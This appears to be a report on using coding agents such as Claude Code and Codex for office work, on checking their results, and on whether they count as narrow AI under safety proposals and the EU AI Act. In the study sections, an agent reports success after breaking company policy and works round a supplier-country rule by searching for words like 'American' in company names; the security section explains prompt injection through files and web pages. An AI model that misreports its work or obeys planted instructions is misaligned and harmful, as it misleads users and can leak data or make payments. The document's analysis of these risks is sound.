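Samples work best when users choose them with likely errors in mind. If ten of the 199 invoices contain scattered errors and the user checks 30 at random, she has about a one in five chance of finding none of them. If only four invoices are wrong, all from the supplier that prints its totals on the second page, she would miss all four about half the time. Checking one invoice from each supplier would find the problem.

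A new session can provide another method, especially if the user withholds the first answer. But two sessions with the same model may both leave out guests' orders for the same reason. For an important figure, calculating it by hand for one month may be a better test than asking three agents.

Fixed checks and judgement can also complement each other. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) scores each of its 50 office tasks with both fixed rules and a model acting as a judge. Similarly, a user can let formulas test whether the amounts add up and decide for herself matters such as whether a £40 shortfall is an agreed discount.

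### Damaged files and hostile instructions

Agents can damage a file while trying to improve it, and in an office that file might be the only current version of a contract. On 23 of the 200 exam tasks, Codex scored lower than the same model did when it wrote a single script without seeing the results. Lv and colleagues found that successive repairs sometimes corrupted working documents.

Copying the whole folder before the agent starts, and keeping the copy where the agent can't reach it, protects files better than Claude Code's undo function. The undo function doesn't cover online accounts, where read-only access is safer whenever the agent only needs to look something up.

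Asking for approval before each action helps only if the user understands the request. Someone who can't read shell commands has little basis for approving one, and after 30 harmless requests she may stop reading them. The agent can explain a command in plain language, but if it has misunderstood the job, its explanation may be wrong too. Limiting which files and accounts the agent can reach doesn't depend on the user spotting a bad command.

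Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a file or web page, is a different risk because it is deliberate. The model receives the user's request and the contents of files as one long text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Office work offers many opportunities for this because invoices, job applications, emails and web pages often come from strangers.

The possible damage depends on what the agent can reach. With access to one folder and no network, it might produce a spreadsheet with false data or delete files. With access to email and a bank account, it might also send out private data or make a payment. Codex's sandbox and Cowork's virtual machine can't fully protect the tools and folders the user has opened to the agent. Cutting off the network prevents many leaks, but it also rules out jobs that need web research.

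For the invoices, the user could give the agent copies of the PDFs and the bank file, turn off its network access and make any payments herself. She would still need to check that the supplier's bank details hadn't changed, because a false invoice can mislead a person as well as an agent.

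## Does this use show that a coding agent is not a narrow system?

This use shows that Claude Code and Codex, as their makers now sell them, are not narrow systems. People regularly use both to write reports, make tables and run systems, so the label "coding" doesn't cover everything these agents do. But the evidence doesn't show whether they do all this work well, or whether someone could build a narrow coding system.

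The answer matters because several proposals for safer AI would restrict general systems but allow strong ones that stay within one domain. Coding is a common example of such a domain.

### What the proposals mean by narrow

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives a common definition of narrow AI as AI that specialises in "one specific task or a few very similar tasks". The proposals use the word "narrow" in different ways.

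*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) classifies systems by their purpose. It proposes banning research towards more capable general models, with exceptions for "application-specific" AI such as self-driving cars.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) looks at how developers build and equip an agent. They can train it on limited data for one task, or distil it from a general model by training it to imitate that model. They can also limit its affordances, the actions it can take.

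For policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) recommends a narrow tool wherever one would solve the problem and the agency has the data and expertise to build it. The paper attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to their bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs.

Anthony Aguirre's table of AI types in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines narrow AI as AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks, such as a chess program. It lists "advanced coding assistants" as an example of a separate category, "tool AI", which combines general-purpose AI, narrow AI and guaranteed human control. The table also lists Claude, the model inside Claude Code, as general-purpose AI. The two entries are compatible because tool AI may contain a general model, but then a coding assistant's safety has to come from control, not narrowness.

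### The argument from use

The argument has three premises:

1. People get results other than software from coding agents at a substantial rate.
2. They do so with the same model, shell and file access that programmers use.
3. A label such as "coding" bounds a system only if the system rarely works outside that domain.

It follows that "coding" doesn't bound what these agents do.

The first premise is well supported as a claim about what people ask for. Analysis and prose made up 13% of Claude Code sessions over seven months and about 20% by the end, and labelling errors would have to be very large to reduce that to almost nothing. The claim that people get the analysis and prose they ask for is less well supported, because Anthropic doesn't publish success rates for such sessions.

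*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) supplies some of the missing evidence. The researchers set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program that businesses use to manage sales, stock and staff. They gave an agent database credentials, a few basic examples of how Odoo stores data, and a tool for running commands in bash, a common shell. In one task, the agent had to supply 40 chairs to one customer and 30 to another, within deadlines and budgets, while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. A program then compared the company's database with the correct result.

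On ten easy tasks, such as creating an order or generating an invoice, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. Its performance broke down on tasks with five or more decisions and five or more constraints, some of which were hard even for people without a computer. These are small tests of 2025 models, so the failures don't establish what current models can't do. The successes are more informative because they show that even an older model with little more than a shell could do ordinary business tasks.

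They also support the second premise, as does the job with the 200 invoices, which needs only files and a shell. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that this works because code is a "universal medium" through which an agent can reason and act in many environments. The premise is less accurate for work in online accounts, because someone first has to connect the agent to them. These connections extend what the agent can reach without changing the model.

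### Most of the work is still software

More than half of Claude Code sessions deal directly with code, and software work is also the most common use of Codex. The name "coding agent" accurately describes the main use of these products.

However, being used mostly for programming isn't enough to exempt a coding agent as a narrow system. The case for exempting a self-driving car is that its software can't draft a contract or search a company's accounts, not that it spends most of its time driving. People wouldn't call a chess program narrow if it spent one session in eight on other tasks.

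A related objection is that much of the non-programming work is still connected to software. This is a good reason to distrust the broad count, and it also weakens the figures for documents. But even if half of the analysis and prose in April's Claude Code sessions served software projects, about one session in ten would still be analysis or writing unrelated to them. Cowork provides stronger evidence because it shares Claude Code's foundations, yet software development makes up less than 9% of its sessions.

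### A share of use doesn't measure breadth

The third premise is the weakest, because a system can be general even if people rarely use it outside its usual domain. An agent that spent 1% of its sessions on tasks from 40 different occupations would have a smaller non-programming share than one that spent 30% of its sessions turning sales tables into monthly totals, but it would have shown far more breadth.

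A single unusual use can therefore be better evidence than a large share. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code, running Opus 5, to write programs that plan a robot's actions and movements. The agent received a task description and access to a simulator, but not the simulator's source code or any human-designed planning methods. As the number of objects grew, its programs stayed fast and solved more problems than a conventional planner. Some used strategies that the researchers hadn't seen in earlier work on these tests, such as moving an object without grasping it.

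Anthropic and OpenAI would probably count that work as programming, because the result is a program. The strict count therefore leaves out another kind of breadth, which is the range of subjects that programming can require. Writing a program to steer a robot, flag missing clauses in a contract or test a trading rule takes knowledge of a different subject each time. In this respect coding is more like writing than like chess, because people code and write in every field.

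Breadth of use alone doesn't show that a coding agent is more than a narrow system. Bookkeepers, scientists and teachers all use Excel, and nobody infers that Excel is a general AI system. A coding agent differs from Excel in that it chooses most of the method, which an Excel user has to supply.

### The model or the tool?

One might also argue that the generality belongs to Claude or GPT, and that the coding tool merely gives people access to it. Changing one part at a time helps to test this. A model trained only on Python would have the same shell in Claude Code, but it might not treat "amount payable" on one invoice as the same thing as "total due" on another. Claude in a chat window without a shell or file access would treat them as the same, and could match a few pasted invoices to their payments, but it couldn't open a folder of 200 files.

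The model therefore supplies the knowledge, and the shell lets it complete the task. The usage data add little for regulators of models, because these models were already clearly general. The data matter more to anyone deciding whether to exempt a *product* because its maker calls it a coding tool, since they show that putting a general model into a coding product doesn't make the model narrow.

### Confining a system by training

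Developers could try to train a model that is good at programming and little else. The use of Claude Code and Codex for non-programming work shows that their models aren't this narrow, but it doesn't show whether such a model is possible.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out that today's best coding models also know about Roman history and home cooking, much of which a coding assistant never needs. A smaller, specialised model might be cheaper and have fewer dangerous abilities, but they found two obstacles to creating one.

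The first is that a model may need broad training to learn a narrow skill. Michaud and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell whether 16 particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. When the training also included four easier tasks, each using four of those digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard task within 2 billion examples. When it included only the hard task, none of the 40 did. The easier tasks apparently taught the networks the intermediate steps. The researchers call the task contrived and note that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text. Programming may depend more on broad training, because a programmer has to understand requests in ordinary language.

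The second obstacle is that skills don't occupy separate parts of a network. The researchers removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, then retrained the rest on Python files. This took less data than training a small model from scratch or distilling one. But after enough retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. With this method, they therefore found no distinct set of "Python neurons" that a developer could keep while discarding the rest.

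The researchers didn't test whether the smaller models had lost their other skills, so a model that predicts Python well might still be able to do the invoice job. Public code contains accounting programs with comments in plain English, and a model could learn a lot about invoices from them.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that narrowness may reduce the reliance on risky generalisation but restricts what the system is useful for. For example, a coding model that couldn't reconcile invoices might also be worse at writing accounting software.

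### Confining a system by permissions and tools

The second method leaves the model unchanged and limits the actions it can take. This works well when the actions belong to one domain. A driving system that can only steer, accelerate and brake can't send an email, however capable its model is. But a coding agent's basic action is to run a command, which isn't specific to programming.

A company might let its agent work only in the folder that holds its source code, with no network access or office programs. The agent then can't open invoices elsewhere on the computer, but if an employee copies the 200 PDFs into the folder, the agent can write a script to read them. Removing a tool may not be enough either, since an agent can write a substitute, as Gemini did in the tests by Singh and colleagues when it could no longer view images. To rule out the invoice job, the company would have to stop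 the agent from running scripts it has written, which would also prevent it from testing its code.

Permissions are good at limiting the damage an agent can do, but poor at keeping the agent to one subject. Nobody set them up to prevent non-programming work in Claude Code, so those sessions don't show that permissions fail.

Aguirre's proposal depends on this kind of control. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, he asks for systems in which people don't delegate key decisions, and for guarantees that limit whatever the AI does on its own. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it, and no usage statistic provides such a guarantee. People already delegate some key decisions to coding agents, such as how to match the shop's orders to its customers.

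Another option is to keep the script the agent wrote and stop using the agent. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler described general ability as something that could come from many AI services, including one that develops new services, "both narrow and broad". A coding agent that writes a script for each job is a modest version of this. The invoice script has a bounded task, defined data and results that an accounts department can check, much like the narrow tools that the paper on policing recommends. The department could test the script once and run it every month without an AI model, but it will probably need the agent again when a new supplier uses a different invoice layout.

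### Confining a system by terms of use

A company can also forbid non-programming work without changing the model or its tools. This would be the weakest limit, because the agent could still do the invoice job, and the rule would work only if users obeyed it or the company enforced it.

To enforce the rule, the company would need a classifier, which would block some programmers by mistake. If 13% of sessions broke the rule, and the classifier caught 90% of those but also flagged 5% of the permitted ones, about 27% of the sessions it blocked would be permitted work. Users could also get around the rule by asking for "a tool that reconciles invoices" instead of a reconciled spreadsheet.

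A company's description of its product also seems to do little to limit how people use it. Users gave Claude Code non-programming work while Anthropic still presented it as a tool for programmers. Anthropic and OpenAI now advertise such uses, so they have little reason to forbid them.

### Reasons to keep coding tools as a category

The best reason to treat coding tools separately is that software is easier to check. Johnston and colleagues describe it as a domain where AI's results are "comparatively easy to verify". A faulty program may crash or fail a test, while a bad business decision often produces no such signal.

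Ivanov and colleagues saw the effect of this in Odoo. When the agent used a wrong field name, it got an error message and corrected the name. When it broke a company policy, it got no such message and almost always reported success. In one task, it had to remove circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed without evidence that they were in a fridge and searched the database for one. The search ran correctly but found no fridge, so the agent concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

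Training on code may teach models to assume that a task has succeeded if the code runs. If so, a good record in programming is weak evidence of how far to trust the same agent with invoices, and a buyer or regulator would have good reason to score the two kinds of work separately.

Coding tools also carry their own risks, even if they are narrow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats AI that could automate much of AI development as a particular concern. Writing AI software is programming, so a system that did nothing but write excellent code could still raise that concern. A separate category for coding agents could therefore justify stricter rules as easily as an exemption.

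These are good reasons to distinguish coding from other uses, but they don't support the assumption that people will use a product sold for coding only to write code.

### Safety tests

Testing a coding agent only on software tasks misses part of what people do with it. Ivanov and colleagues argue that few existing tests require an agent both to understand a business rule and to carry it out in code. In SWE-bench, agents fix bugs in real software projects, and in Terminal-Bench they build or configure systems, but neither test contains much business context. In τ-bench, agents apply rules such as an airline's policy on changing tickets, but the database and tools are much simpler than real business software.

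In the clearest example, an agent was told to buy only from American suppliers. The database had a field for each supplier's country, but the agent's script searched company names for words such as "American" or "Northern". The script would have passed a test that checked only whether the code ran. If the rule had come from a trade law, the agent could have broken the law without producing an error.

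The share of sessions doesn't show how much testing each kind of work needs. A single wrong payment can do more harm than 100 badly written memos, and an agent that damages a live system while programming may do more harm than either. Testers could use the published categories to decide what to include in their tests, and then set priorities by the possible damage.

### Laws that depend on purpose

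A rule based on a product's intended purpose is hard to apply to a coding agent, because users keep finding new uses for it. If a law set strict duties for systems intended to sort job applications, a coding agent might not be covered when it was released. A recruiter could then use it to sort a folder of applications, without any change to the product.

The EU AI Act avoids much of this problem for models because *Recital 97* bases the definition of a general-purpose AI model on what the model can do. Such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Selling a model as a coding model therefore doesn't take it out of the definition.

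The European Commission published guidelines on these rules in July 2025. Under the indicative test described in its *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test has exceptions in both directions, for models that are less or more general than it suggests. The law firm Freshfields gives speech transcription and image upscaling as examples of tasks too narrow to qualify. The maker of a large coding model could try to claim that coding is also too narrow, but that would be difficult if a fifth of its users' sessions produced reports and analyses.

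The label would have even larger consequences under Aguirre's plan in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would make developers strictly liable (liable even without fault) for harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient guarantees of safety and control. Usage data like Anthropic's would be strong evidence against a claim that Claude Code is narrow, so Anthropic would have to rely on one of the other grounds.

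### Statistics about jobs

Counting all use of coding agents as programming also distorts estimates of how AI affects work. Suppose the total number of Claude Code sessions doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, while analysis and prose rose from 10% to 20% of them. If every session were counted as programming, programming would appear to have doubled, when analysis and prose had quadrupled and everything else had grown by 78%.

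Classifying every coding-agent session as software work also attributes work to the wrong occupations. An accountant's reconciliation would count as evidence that AI is changing programmers' jobs, and accounting would seem less affected than it is. Anthropic, whose occupation labels avoid this error, suggests that Claude Code may preview where knowledge work in general is headed. Analysts could hardly investigate that with misclassified data.

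Labour statistics need to record both workers' occupations and what they produce. The statistics would then show when a lawyer makes software, which may be one of the larger changes coding agents bring to her job.
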